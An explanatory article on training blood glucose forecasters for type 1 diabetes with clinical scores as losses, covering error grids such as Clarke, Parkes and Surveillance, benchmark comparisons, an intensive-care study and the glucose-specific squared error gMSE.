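# Training neural forecasters on clinical evaluation scores, and the risk of optimising the score instead of the goal

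## Loss functions, evaluation scores and glucose forecasting

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts later measurements from recent ones. Training adjusts its weights, which are thousands or millions of numbers, to reduce the average of a formula called the loss (or training objective) over past data. Developers then judge the finished model with a second formula, the evaluation score (or metric), on data not used in training. The two formulas often differ because the loss has to suit the mechanics of training, while the score should suit the people who will use the forecast. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) named this gap the "loss-metric mismatch".

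The mismatch matters most when errors of the same size cause different amounts of harm. For example, a blood glucose forecast that is 35 mg/dL too high may be harmless in one part of the range but hide an emergency in another. Several research groups have therefore tried to account for the clinical danger of an error in the loss function. However, a better score may not mean less harm to patients.

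### From sensor readings to a forecast

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it from outside. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), and too little allows hyperglycaemia (above 180 mg/dL). Severe lows can bring confusion, seizure, coma or death, while long-standing highs damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and extreme highs can be life-threatening (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026, *From Prediction to Practice*). Definitions of severe hypoglycaemia vary. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 40 mg/dL, while *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (Cinar, van den Boom and Maleshkova, 2026) sets it at 54 mg/dL.

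Glucose forecasters are trained on records from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that typically reports a value every five minutes. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings are somewhat noisy and can lag behind blood glucose. To make training examples, researchers slide a window along the record. At each position, the readings up to that moment become the input, and the reading 30 or 60 minutes later becomes the target. Khadem and colleagues trace the customary use of these horizons to two public forecasting challenges, in 2018 and 2020.

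One of the networks in *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for type 1 diabetes, is an LSTM, which processes a series step by step while carrying a running summary forward. Its input is 180 five-minute steps, or 15 hours, of glucose readings, insulin doses and logged carbohydrates. It outputs twelve glucose forecasts, at five-minute intervals up to 60 minutes ahead. The paper's best network, GluForecast, outputs the expected *change* in glucose, which the software adds to the last reading.

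If GluForecast output only zeros, it would reproduce the persistence forecast, which assumes that glucose will stay at the last reading. Persistence needs no training and is surprisingly hard to beat by a wide margin. On MetaboNet-Bench, its root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) is 26.3 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 41.5 at 60, compared with 20.0 and 33.2 for GluForecast. *GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent built on a large language model that writes and runs a new analysis for every forecast, using meals, heart rate and activity as well as glucose. On nine test participants, some of them without diabetes, the agent reached 16.4 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 22.1 at 60, compared with 20.4 and 29.2 for persistence. Up to an hour ahead, the best forecasters on these two benchmarks therefore have errors about a fifth to a quarter lower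 than persistence.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) builds that comparison into the score. It is the model's mean absolute error divided by that of persistence, so a value above 1 is worse than persistence. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), which proposed MASE, divides by the error of persistence one step ahead on the training data. Glucose papers such as *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) instead divide by the error of persistence at the same horizon as the forecast. With five-minute steps, the choice makes a large difference. Persistence on MetaboNet-Bench has an RMSE of only 5.7 mg/dL at five minutes, so GluForecast's 30-minute error is 3.5 times the one-step figure but 0.76 times the same-horizon one. These ratios use RMSE rather than mean absolute error, but the choice affects MASE in the same way. The same-horizon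 version is more useful in practice because it shows whether the model beats persistence at the horizon being forecast.

### How mini-batch training works

Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one short routine thousands of times. Software draws a mini-batch, a small random group of examples; Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*, put the typical size at 32 to 512. It runs them through the network, computes the loss on each, and works out the gradient, a list of slopes that records how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Then every weight takes a small step downhill:

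new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the mini-batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and its popular variants differ mainly in how they scale the steps.

A mini-batch is only a sample, so its gradient is noisy. If the full loss is an average of one term per example, the batch gradient is still unbiased, meaning that over many random draws it averages out to the gradient over the entire dataset. Without that property, training on small batches would move the weights towards something other than the stated objective.

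An example's influence on the weights during training depends on the slope of the loss at its forecast. For a true value y and a forecast ŷ, squared error is (ŷ − y)² and its slope is 2(ŷ − y), so an error of 35 mg/dL has seven times the influence of an error of 5 mg/dL. Absolute error, |ŷ − y|, has a slope of plus or minus 1 whatever the size of the error. Averaging the squared errors over examples gives the mean squared error (MSE), and averaging the absolute errors gives the mean absolute error (MAE).

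### What squared and absolute error make a model predict

The same 15 hours of history can precede quite different futures. Suppose that after one particular history, glucose ends up at 100 mg/dL four times in five and at 60 the fifth time. The network has to give a single forecast, ŷ, for all five cases. Expected squared error is lowest where 0.8 × (100 − ŷ) equals 0.2 × (ŷ − 60), which gives the mean, 92. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, 100, because each case has the same influence on the forecast however far away it is, and four of the five are at 100. Both forecasts are above 70, so an alarm that waits for a forecast under 70 won't sound, despite a one-in-five chance of hypoglycaemia. This can happen even when training has worked correctly and the network has found the forecast that minimises the loss.

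*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a worse forecaster can win when the score doesn't match the question. In its simulation of a volatile asset price, an expert who knows the exact process reports the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always answers 0.05. The expert has the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The expert could have reduced that error to 0.86 by reporting medians, but hadn't been told that absolute error would be the test. Gneiting recommends either announcing the score in advance or asking for a named quantity, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and using a score that fits it. This is a respectable argument for training on the evaluation score, since a model can be optimised for that score only if the score is in the loss.

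Rare lows are a further problem, and switching between MSE and MAE doesn't solve it, because both give every example the same weight in the average. Suppose 2 percent of targets are low, with errors about as large there as anywhere else. Halving every error on the lows then reduces the MSE by 1.5 percent, but so does reducing all the other errors by 0.8 percent. Under MAE, reducing the other errors by about 1 percent has the same effect as halving those on the lows. An extreme form of this problem occurs in image segmentation. In *A Boundary-Metric Evaluation Protocol for Whiteboard Stroke Segmentation Under Extreme Imbalance* (2026), pen strokes cover about 1.8 percent of the pixels, so a model that labels every pixel "background" is more than 98 percent accurate, and the usual loss provides almost no signal about the strokes.

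The glucose results partly fit this picture. On MetaboNet-Bench, a straight line through the last 15 minutes of readings is the worst forecaster overall at 30 minutes, with an RMSE of 30.6 mg/dL, worse even than persistence. Yet in the lowest glucose ranges, Jeffries and colleagues found it the best at horizons up to 30 minutes. They suggest that trained models may not generalise well there. But some of the effect comes from sorting test cases by what happened afterwards. A model that correctly predicts the mean will always look poor on cases picked because they turned out low. In the toy example, a forecaster that always predicts 60 after that history is perfect on the lows and 40 mg/dL out the other four times.

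### Three conditions for using a score as a loss

Training a forecaster directly on a clinical score instead of MSE works in mini-batches only if the score gives a useful gradient, splits into a sum over examples, and stays stable when the examples that matter are rare. Many sensible scores fail at least one of these conditions.

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of dangerous errors. Clinicians often grade forecasts with an error grid, a chart that sorts pairs of true and predicted values into zones by clinical danger, and a natural score is the number of pairs in the bad zones. If the true value is 60, the forecast is 95 and the zone boundary is at 70 (a simplification of a real grid), improving the forecast to 94 leaves the count at one. The count changes only when the forecast reaches the boundary, where it drops straight to zero. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary,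 where it is undefined, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

The standard fix is to replace the count with a smooth proxy, and *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (2023) describes many such proxies. One could replace the jump at 70 with an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−(ŷ − 70)/s)), where s sets its width. Increasing s makes the curve smoother but less like the count. With s at 1 mg/dL the curve is close to the count, but its slope at 95 is about one hundred-billionth, which is too small to help training. With s at 10 the slope there is a usable 0.007, but a forecast of 65, which the count does not treat as an error, now counts as 0.38 of one.

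RMSE is differentiable, but the RMSE of a dataset is not the mean of the RMSEs of its batches. Suppose two mini-batches of equal size have MSEs of 4 and 100. Their RMSEs are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the pooled examples have an MSE of 52 and so an RMSE of 7.2. A network that trains on batch RMSE is therefore minimising something other than the RMSE of the dataset. It also gives less weight to batches with large errors, because the gradient of RMSE is the gradient of MSE divided by twice the RMSE, which is 4 in the easy batch and 20 in the hard one. Compared with training on MSE, the hard batch has one fifth as much influence relative to the easy one. Li and Wu treat the general case, in which a score couples all the examples together. They distinguish this kind of bias from ordinary sampling noise, because it comes from applying the formula to only part of the data.

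Minimising MSE over a dataset also minimises RMSE over it, because taking a square root never changes an ordering. Jeffries and colleagues can therefore train networks on MSE and judge them on RMSE without much of a mismatch, although GluForecast's loss also gives the 60-minute forecast twice the weight of the five-minute one. The two measures can disagree when RMSE is averaged across participants, as Sun and colleagues do, which is a reasonable way of treating people equally. Two participants with MSEs of 4 and 100 have RMSEs of 2 and 10, which average 6, and the model with the lowest pooled MSE may not have the lowest average RMSE. For scores that can't be optimised through a simpler loss, *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* (2014) describes collecting examples in a memory buffer before each update, and Li and Wu keep stored outputs for the examples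 outside the current batch.

The rarity of lows also makes training harder. Recall is the share of true lows that the forecasts catch, so it is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a batch with no lows. If 2 percent of targets are low and a batch holds 32 independent examples, 52 percent of batches contain no lows. In a batch with one low, recall is either 0 or 100 percent. Rarity can also cause problems for scores that are sums over examples. Multiplying the squared error on every low by 50 leaves the batch gradient unbiased, but the gradient then swings between batches with no lows and batches in which one low outweighs the other 31 examples.

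Larger batches help, and so does controlling how many rare cases each batch contains. *Stochastic Optimization of Areas Under Precision-Recall Curves with Provable Convergence* (2021) uses a sampler that puts a few rare cases, for instance two, into every batch. With two lows in a batch of 32, lows are about three times as common as in the 2 percent example, and the forecasts will become biased low unless the loss corrects for this.

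### Loss, score, decision and harm

A forecaster can be trained on a score that meets all three conditions, but those conditions don't make the score a measure of safety. Safety also depends on the decision that the forecast informs and the harm that follows from that decision.

A network that feeds a low-glucose alarm might be trained with squared error as its loss and chosen over its rivals for its score, the RMSE on held-out patients. The decision is whether to sound the alarm. Under Namazi and Shakeri's rule, it sounds if any predicted value in the next hour falls below a cutoff, which they tune separately from the 70 mg/dL threshold that defines a real low. The harm might be a seizure at night, or a person who has stopped responding to the device after too many false alerts.

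Each of these can change without the others changing. For the history with the forecast of 92, an alarm with a cutoff at 70 never sounds, while one with a cutoff at 95 catches every low but gives four false alarms for each true one. The network, its loss and its RMSE are identical in both cases. More accurate forecasts between 120 and 160 mg/dL improve the RMSE but may not change any alarms. Namazi and Shakeri point out that most readings in real data fall outside acute events, so a forecaster can have a low RMSE and still give poor warnings.

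It is easy to measure how far loss and score disagree. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026), a paper on predicting survival times, tracks how closely the two agree in ranking the successive stages of a training run, and how much score a developer gives up by keeping the model with the lowest loss. The mismatch between score and harm is harder to measure because it depends on what people and insulin pumps do with the forecast.

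Training a forecaster directly on a clinical score removes the mismatch between the loss and the score, but the forecaster can then improve its score without reducing harm wherever the two differ. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises the measure. A clinical score that ranked ordinary forecasters sensibly may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of forecasters trained on it.

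## Error grids and composite scores for comparing glucose models

Error grids express clinical judgement as a number. For each pair of true and reported glucose values, clinicians judge what someone would do on seeing the reported value and how much harm that could cause. Researchers then turn those judgements into zones and count the pairs in each zone.

### The Clarke grid

The most commonly used grid comes from *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987) and is named after the paper's lead author, Clarke. It was designed to judge home glucose meters. Earlier studies had mostly reported the accuracy of these meters in ways that may not be clinically useful. *Error grid analysis*, a guide from the research company Profil, describes each zone by the treatment decision that the reading leads to. The table gives one example per zone, in mg/dL.

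| Zone | Result of acting on the reading | True value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct treatment | 150 | 170 |
| B | Wrong by more than 20 percent, but harmless | 150 | 200 |
| C | Overcorrection | 150 | 280 |
| D | No treatment for a real low or high | 60 | 95 |
| E | The opposite of the right treatment | 60 | 200 |

In the zone C example, someone with a glucose level of 150 mg/dL might take enough insulin to cause low blood glucose. In the zone E example, someone who needs sugar might take insulin instead.

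Zone A covers readings within 20 percent of the true value. It also covers cases where the reading and the true value are both below 70, according to *Noninvasive Continuous Glucose Monitoring Using Multimodal Near-Infrared, Temperature, and Pressure Signals*. A reading of 69 for a true value of 40 is therefore in zone A. The person should take sugar at either value.

Developers usually summarise the grid as the share of pairs in zone A, or the share in zones A and B together, which they call "clinically acceptable". Zone B is very wide in places. The lower part of zone C starts at a true value of 130, so a reading of 40 for a true value of 100 still counts as acceptable. A small change in the reading can also move a pair from zone A to zone D. With a true value of 60, a reading of 69 is in zone A and a reading of 73 is in zone D.

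### The Parkes, Surveillance and DTS grids

Parkes, Slatin and colleagues (2000), in *A new consensus error grid to evaluate the clinical significance of inaccuracies*, asked 100 diabetes experts to assign every possible meter error to one of five risk categories, from no effect on treatment to dangerous consequences. This produced one grid for type 1 diabetes and one for type 2, both with nested zones that avoid the older grid's abrupt jumps. The type 1 grid rated 98.6 percent of readings that 152 patients had taken themselves as clinically acceptable, while the older grid rated 95 percent of the same readings as acceptable. The difference arose only because the experts had drawn the zone boundaries in different places.

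The Surveillance Error Grid came from a larger survey by the Diabetes Technology Society (DTS), which Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton (2014), in *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis*, describe. It involved 206 clinicians and four patient scenarios, two with type 1 diabetes and two with type 2. Each clinician took two scenarios and first gave the glucose ranges in which they would choose each of five actions:

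- emergency treatment for a low
- sugar by mouth
- no action
- insulin, or exercise and less food
- emergency treatment for a high.

They then rated the risk, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), of acting on the meter's value instead of the true one.

One clinician's answers give risk scores that change in steps, because the risk changes only where the chosen action changes. The steps fall in slightly different places in each set of answers, so averaging 412 sets produces a nearly smooth slope. The result is a table of 337,561 risk scores, one for every pair of whole numbers from 20 to 600 mg/dL. The clinicians agreed fairly well. *The surveillance error grid* (2014) reports consistent action boundaries across the four scenarios and only small differences between clinicians in the United States and elsewhere.

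Ten years later the society turned this surface back into five zones with straight borders, the DTS grid. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (Klonoff, Freckmann and Pleus, 2024) describes how 89 experts smoothed the Surveillance grid's borders, defined zones that apply equally to fingerstick meters and CGMs, and made a separate matrix for errors in a CGM's trend arrows. The older CG-EGA also grades rates of change. The paper also compares the grid with the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average error as a percentage of the true value. Across 31 accuracy studies, MARD was about 0.33 points lower for each extra percentage point of readings in zone A.

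### From meter readings to forecasts

These grids rate readings of present glucose, but forecasts differ from readings in ways that affect the rating. If a forecast of 60 mg/dL prompts someone to eat, and eating keeps their glucose at 90, the forecast counts as an error of 30 mg/dL even though it may have prevented a low. Forecasters also issue a new forecast every five minutes. A low that one 30-minute forecast misses may appear in the next, 25 minutes before it happens, but a grid scores each pair of forecast and measured glucose separately.

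Even for meters, Kovatchev and colleagues write that an inaccurate reading only "occasionally" leads to inappropriate treatment, because people also draw on experience and their situation. Some forecasting papers are less careful about linking error to harm. *An Artificial Neural Network-based Predictive Model* reports that more than 99 percent of its forecasts for hospital patients fall in the acceptable Clarke zones, and concludes that the forecasts would not lead to inaccurate insulin therapy.

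A model can miss many high glucose values even when all its forecasts are in Clarke zones A and B. In *Evaluation of a Model for Glycemic Prediction in Critically Ill Surgical Patients*, all 9,405 forecasts were in these zones, yet the model correctly predicted only 53.6 percent of elevated values. For example, a forecast of 170 for a true value of 200 misses a high but is in zone A because its error is 15 percent. The five test patients also had no lows, so the result can't show whether the model would miss hypoglycaemia.

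Forecasting studies can also apply looser thresholds than those used for meters. *Machine learning-based glucose prediction*, part of the Maastricht Study in the Netherlands, rated 98.4 to 99.2 percent of its 60-minute forecasts for people with type 2 diabetes as clinically safe on the Surveillance grid. It counted risk scores up to 1.0 as safe, whereas Kovatchev and colleagues count a pair as at risk above 0.5. In their simulation, a meter that only just met the international accuracy standard had about 0.5 percent of its readings above 1.0. The Maastricht forecasts had 0.8 to 1.6 percent above 1.0, so a meter with the same distribution would probably have failed the standard. Missing a meter standard is not a serious fault in an hour-ahead forecast, but a reader told that over 98 percent of the forecasts were safe would not expect it.

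*Conditional Diffusion–Augmented Cascaded Multi-View Attention BiLSTM for Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Estimation*, a 2026 paper on estimating current glucose, reports Clarke zones but does not treat them as evidence of safety on their own.

### A composite metric for forecasts

Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues (2025), in *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy*, designed a score specifically for forecasts. Their criticism of RMSE is similar to Namazi and Shakeri's: because most readings are in range, RMSE favours models that nearly always predict in-range values. The forecast of 92 in the earlier example shows this behaviour.

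The composite glucose prediction metric (CGPM) has three parts. The first is RMSE. The second is temporal gain, usually defined as the forecast horizon minus the forecast's lag behind the true curve. If a 30-minute forecast follows the true curve 20 minutes late, its gain is 10 minutes, and persistence has a gain of zero. The third is a geometric mean that summarises how well the model predicts glycaemic events. Because a geometric mean multiplies its components, a model that correctly predicts 98 percent of in-range values but none of the lows would score zero on the geometric mean of those two rates, compared with 49 percent on their ordinary average.

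A score that combines glucose errors in mmol/L or mg/dL with minutes of warning and detection rates has to weight them against each other, and there is no obvious clinical source for the weights. Wolff and colleagues therefore also use Pareto analysis, which drops a model if another matches or beats it on every criterion. Suppose model X has an RMSE of 20 and catches 30 percent of lows, model Y has 22 and 60 percent, and model Z has 23 and 50 percent. Z drops out because Y is better on both criteria. The developer still has to choose between X and Y by deciding how much average accuracy to give up to catch more lows.

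The companion loss function emphasises clinically critical values during training. It is separate from the CGPM, which would be hard to use in mini-batches because lag is a property of a whole curve and detection rates are unstable when a batch has few events. Wolff and colleagues tested the loss on ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, using the public OhioT1DM dataset. They compared it with ordinary ridge regression, persistence, a naive linear regression and a physiology-based model. The data-driven model with the lowest RMSE predicted events poorly, and ridge regression with the custom loss predicted them better.

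This is good evidence that the loss can shift a model's errors away from rare events, but weaker evidence of clinical benefit, because the loss and the metric emphasise much the same events and the comparison involved no treatment decisions. Wolff and colleagues call for clinical validation of both the loss and the metric.

### How MetaboNet-Bench ranks models

MetaboNet-Bench reports RMSE, MARD and DTS zones side by side, with 30 minutes as its main horizon. These are the results that Jeffries and colleagues give for its eight models:

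| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | MARD (%) | Zone A (%) | Zones C–E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 19.95 | 10.76 | 87.65 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 20.06 | 10.89 | 87.44 | 0.53 |
| UniTS (general time-series model) | 20.44 | 10.93 | 87.25 | 0.57 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 20.84 | 11.27 | 86.55 | 0.61 |
| Gluformer (glucose-only network) | 21.97 | 11.69 | 85.69 | 0.64 |
| Ridge regression | 22.03 | 11.94 | 85.34 | 0.82 |
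| Persistence | 26.28 | 13.80 | 80.77 | 1.37 |
| Straight line | 30.60 | 15.54 | 77.03 | 2.59 |

Every column ranks the models in the same order, apart from a tie for first place in zones C to E, so the error grid isn't needed to pick the best overall of these models. But they range from a straight line to a purpose-built neural network, and almost any sensible score would separate them. Developers more often choose between close variants, which the scores can rank differently. When Jeffries and colleagues added carbohydrate logs to a glucose-only LSTM, its RMSE improved from 20.59 to 20.46, but its share of predictions in zone A fell from 86.9 to 86.3 percent.

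The size of the gaps between models also depends on the measure. Gluformer and ridge regression are almost level on RMSE, but ridge has over a quarter more forecasts in the dangerous zones. The shared ranking doesn't show some important weaknesses. The LSTM, in second place throughout, consistently predicts glucose that is too high, an error that conceals lows. The straight line does well on lows at short range, but this doesn't show in any column, including RMSE and the DTS zones. Jeffries and colleagues warn that their benchmark isn't designed to establish whether a forecaster is safe in use.

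### The Columbia intensive-care study

A score can be tested more directly by checking whether it tracks the treatment that forecasts would lead to. Hripcsak and Albers (2022), in *Evaluating Prediction of Continuous Clinical Values*, did this with records from the neurological intensive care unit at Columbia University's medical centre. From 852 patients, they selected those who stayed more than four days and had at least 20 glucose measurements a day, excluding patients with type 1 diabetes. They then drew nine at random, checking that some had received insulin and some had not. They stopped at nine because extracting every measurement, insulin dose, feed and glucose infusion took so much work.

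Each forecaster was a set of equations rather than a neural network, and a technique called data assimilation adjusted the equations' parameters to the patient after each new measurement. In the simplest model, glucose decayed towards the patient's average. Two "ultradian" models, one short and one long, reproduced the body's 100- to 150-minute glucose oscillations, and a fourth model included meals. Some models failed to converge for some patients, leaving 29 of a possible 36 runs.

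Hripcsak and Albers scored every run with 13 metrics. One was RMSE, and three came from the Parkes grid: the average zone, the root mean square zone and the worst zone. Five more used a transformed glucose scale built from rough penalties. The penalty was 1 at a glucose of 120 mg/dL and rose tenfold at each level of severity, up to 100,000 for death. They took the logarithm because the raw penalties put too much weight on extreme events. On this scale, 40 mg/dL is −0.25 and 65 is −0.15, while 250 is 0.18 and 350 is 0.24, so mistaking 40 for 65 counts for more than mistaking 250 for 350.

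The last four metrics measured how treatment would differ if it were based on the forecasts. The researchers ran the unit's insulin guideline twice for each patient, first on the measured values and then on the forecasts. They recorded the largest gap between the two insulin rates and the differences in emergency glucose, orders to withhold insulin and calls to a doctor.

RMSE, the transformed scores and the Parkes scores correlated fairly well with one another. Hripcsak and Albers found "only mediocre correlation" between all the treatment metrics and RMSE, on either glucose scale. They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many correlated ones. With two factors, the metrics split by whether they were sensitive to low-glucose or high-glucose errors. The treatment metrics formed a separate third factor. The average Parkes zone grouped with the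 transformed glucose error, not with the treatment metrics.

In the published results for the 29 runs, RMSE has a correlation of 0.71 with the average Parkes zone and 0.53 with the insulin gap. The correlation between the average Parkes zone and the insulin gap is only 0.35, so the clinical grid followed the insulin gap less closely than RMSE did. Without one patient who had an extreme gap of 12.5 units per hour, the correlations with the insulin gap rise to 0.61 for RMSE and 0.39 for the average Parkes zone.

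These correlations mostly reflect which patients were hard to predict. A developer needs a score that can be used to choose the right model for a given patient, and RMSE and Parkes scores were less reliable for that. The insulin gap differed between models in only five of the nine patients. The model with the lowest RMSE had the smallest insulin gap, or tied for it, in just two of those five, and choosing by average Parkes zone did no better. In patient 6, the long ultradian model had a lower RMSE than the short one (33 mg/dL compared with 54) and a much better Parkes score, but its insulin gap was larger (4 units per hour compared with 2).

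Part of the explanation may be that the guideline depends on changes in glucose as well as levels. In the paper's example, a first measurement of 220 mg/dL starts insulin at 2 units per hour, and a second of 190 reduces the rate to 1 because of a rule for falls of 21 to 49 mg/dL in that range. Forecasts of 200 and 190 would both be within 10 percent of the measurements, but a fall of 10 doesn't trigger that rule, so the patient could receive a different dose. A score that grades each value separately can't detect this error in the predicted change.

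The study included only nine patients, with several runs from each, and other hospitals use different insulin protocols. Hripcsak and Albers tested only single-value forecasts, although the predicted chance of a severe low might matter more. They also had no outcome data, and the largest insulin gap at any one moment is itself a noisy proxy for harm.

### Training on a grid

A count of pairs in zones would need smoothing before it could serve as a loss, but the Surveillance grid is easier to adapt. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* interpolates the grid's table into a continuous risk from 0 to 4 and averages that risk over all forecasts. The paper uses this average as an evaluation score, but it could also serve as a loss on mini-batches, because each forecast contributes separately and the risk has a usable slope across much of the grid.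 Near the diagonal, where clinicians saw almost no risk, the slope would be close to zero, so training would do little to improve forecasts that were already roughly right.

A harder problem is that, even if smoothing works perfectly, the network can learn forecasts that score well but make poor alarms. In the earlier example, the same history leads to a glucose of 100 mg/dL four times in five and 60 the fifth time. If the loss penalises pairs outside Clarke zones A and B, the network can avoid every penalty by always forecasting 65, which is in zone A when glucose turns out to be 60 and in zone B when it turns out to be 100. The model would be 100 percent "clinically acceptable", but an alarm set at 70 would be false four times out of five. If the loss instead penalises every pair outside zone A, the best forecast is anything between 80 and 120, which is in zone A four times out of five.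 The alarm would then never sound, even when glucose was going to fall to 60.

Two standard summaries of the same grid would therefore train the network to do opposite things. This is not a flaw in the grid as a chart for assessing meters, because one unnecessary snack at 100 mg/dL does little harm and meter errors don't come from a network that has learned the grid's borders. A network trained on the grid would repeat a lightly penalised error whenever doing so improved its score, and the score doesn't account for a person who stops responding to the alarm.

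The Columbia results make this more worrying, because the Parkes grid tracked insulin doses poorly even among models not trained on it. Optimising a forecaster for the grid would give it more opportunity to improve the score in ways that don't affect treatment or that make treatment worse. The study didn't test this, since none of its models used a grid as its loss.

There is still a good case for the grids, because they separate a missed low from a harmless error at 250, which RMSE can't do. The Surveillance grid is also based on judgements that were consistent across patient types and professions. In some cases a grid may be a better guide than the Columbia insulin gap, since a brief difference in dose at high glucose can be harmless and a grid would rightly not penalise it. Khadem and colleagues prefer grids to RMSE or MAE for assessing clinical safety, and recommend the Surveillance grid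 where a continuous measure of risk is useful. A grid can also reveal gross failures in a finished model, such as the 2.6 percent of the straight line's forecasts that fell in the dangerous DTS zones. This check is more independent if the developers kept the grid out of the loss.

At the *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, Martha Lyon of the University of Saskatchewan described the insulin dose error assessment grid, which sorts glucose errors by the insulin dosing error they would cause under a hospital's own protocol. This grid, too, is for comparing glucose measurements, and Lyon presented it as a complement to the Parkes and Surveillance grids.

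## Glucose-specific squared error: one formula for ranking and training

Training directly on Clarke zones can reward forecasts that make poor alarms. *A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models* (Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli, 2012) avoids this by keeping the squared error and using the Clarke grid only to guide how heavily each error counts. Its glucose-specific mean squared error (gMSE) adds weight when a forecast is too high while glucose is low, or too low while glucose is high, because those errors can hide an emergency.

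They proposed gMSE both for ranking finished forecasters and for fitting a model's parameters to data (what engineers call identification). The group's earlier paper, *A new index to optimally design and compare continuous glucose monitoring* (Facchinetti, Sparacino and Cobelli, 2011), had already proposed a different index for both comparing prediction methods and tuning their settings.

### The formula and its constants

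For a true value y and a forecast ŷ, gMSE is the average over all examples of

P(y, ŷ) × (ŷ − y)²

where the penalty P is

P(y, ŷ) = 1 + α_L × S((T_L − y)/β_L) × S((ŷ − y)/γ_L) + α_H × S((y − T_H)/β_H) × S((y − ŷ)/γ_H)

S is a sigmoid, a smooth step that rises from 0 when its input is 0 or less to 1 when its input is 1 or more. Multiplying two sigmoids works like a gradual "and", so the α_L term adds weight only if glucose is low and the forecast is too high, and the α_H term only if glucose is high and the forecast is too low. Otherwise P is 1 and the formula is ordinary squared error.

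Contreras, Oviedo and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, and Zhu, Uduku and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing self-management in type 1 diabetes with wearables and deep learning*, give the same eight constants:

| Constant | Lows | Highs |
|---|---|---|
| α, the largest extra weight | 1.5 | 1 |
| T, the true glucose where the penalty begins (mg/dL) | 85 | 155 |
| β, how far past T it reaches full strength (mg/dL) | 30 | 100 |
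| γ, the size of error at which it reaches full strength (mg/dL) | 10 | 20 |

A badly missed low therefore counts for up to 2.5 times its squared error, and a badly missed high for up to 2 times. The low penalty begins at 85, reaches half strength at 70, the threshold for hypoglycaemia, and reaches full strength at 55. The high penalty builds much more slowly, from 155 to 255. At 180, where hyperglycaemia begins, it adds only about 10 percent.

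Suppose the true value is 60 mg/dL and two forecasts, 40 and 80, each miss it by 20. The true value is 25/30 of the way through the low transition. With S(u) = 10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵, a common polynomial for a smooth step, the sigmoid for low glucose is 0.965. Another smooth curve would change the results slightly. The forecast of 80 is more than 10 mg/dL too high, so the sigmoid for overestimation is 1 and P is 1 + 1.5 × 0.965, or about 2.45.

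| Forecast | Squared error | Penalty | Penalised error | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 2.45 | 980 | +98 |
| 40 | 400 | 1 | 400 | −40 |

Under plain squared error, the slopes would be +40 and −40, so the two examples would influence the weights equally. Under gMSE, the overestimate has about two and a half times as much influence as the underestimate. Smaller overestimates also get extra influence. A forecast of 65 has a slope of about 24 instead of 10, partly because of the penalty itself and partly because the penalty is still growing at that point.

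Contreras and colleagues show how the penalty differs between low and high glucose with two errors of 25 mg/dL. Forecasting 75 when glucose is 50 gives a penalised error of about 1,560, while forecasting 150 when it is 175 gives about 660.

The penalty covers missed lows and missed highs, but not every error that the Clarke grid treats as dangerous. A forecast of 280 for a true value of 150 is in zone C, but P is 1, so the error gets no extra weight. False warnings of a low get no extra weight either. The formula also doesn't account for whether the forecast is rising or falling at the right speed. A later loss, gcMSE, was designed to do so.

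### What gMSE makes a model predict

In the earlier example, the same history is followed by a glucose of 100 mg/dL four times in five and 60 the fifth time. Squared error is lowest at a forecast of 92. gMSE gives the low reading 2.45 times as much weight as squared error does, which brings the best forecast down to about 85. The forecast of 65 that scored so well on Clarke zones has about twice the gMSE of 85, because it is 35 mg/dL too low four times in five.

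But 85 is still above 70, so an alarm set at 70 doesn't sound. For these two outcomes, training on squared error brings the forecast below 70 only if the chance of the low is more than 75 percent. Training on gMSE lowers that threshold to about 55 percent, but a person who wants to be warned of a one-in-five chance of hypoglycaemia would still need a different alarm cutoff.

The forecast also becomes a weighted compromise that leans towards dangerous outcomes, rather than the expected glucose level. An insulin-dosing program that treated 85 as the expected value would be using a biased number.

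### Why it suits mini-batch training

Each term in gMSE depends on one true value and one forecast, so the mini-batch gradient of gMSE is unbiased, as it is for MSE. As with MSE and RMSE, developers can train on gMSE and report its square root, gRMSE, which is in mg/dL.

The sigmoids keep the loss free of jumps like those at the edge of a Clarke zone. The penalty starts at zero and grows with the forecast error. It also changes smoothly with the true value, which is useful because CGM readings are noisy, and it would make little sense to give a reading of 69 the full penalty and one of 71 none.

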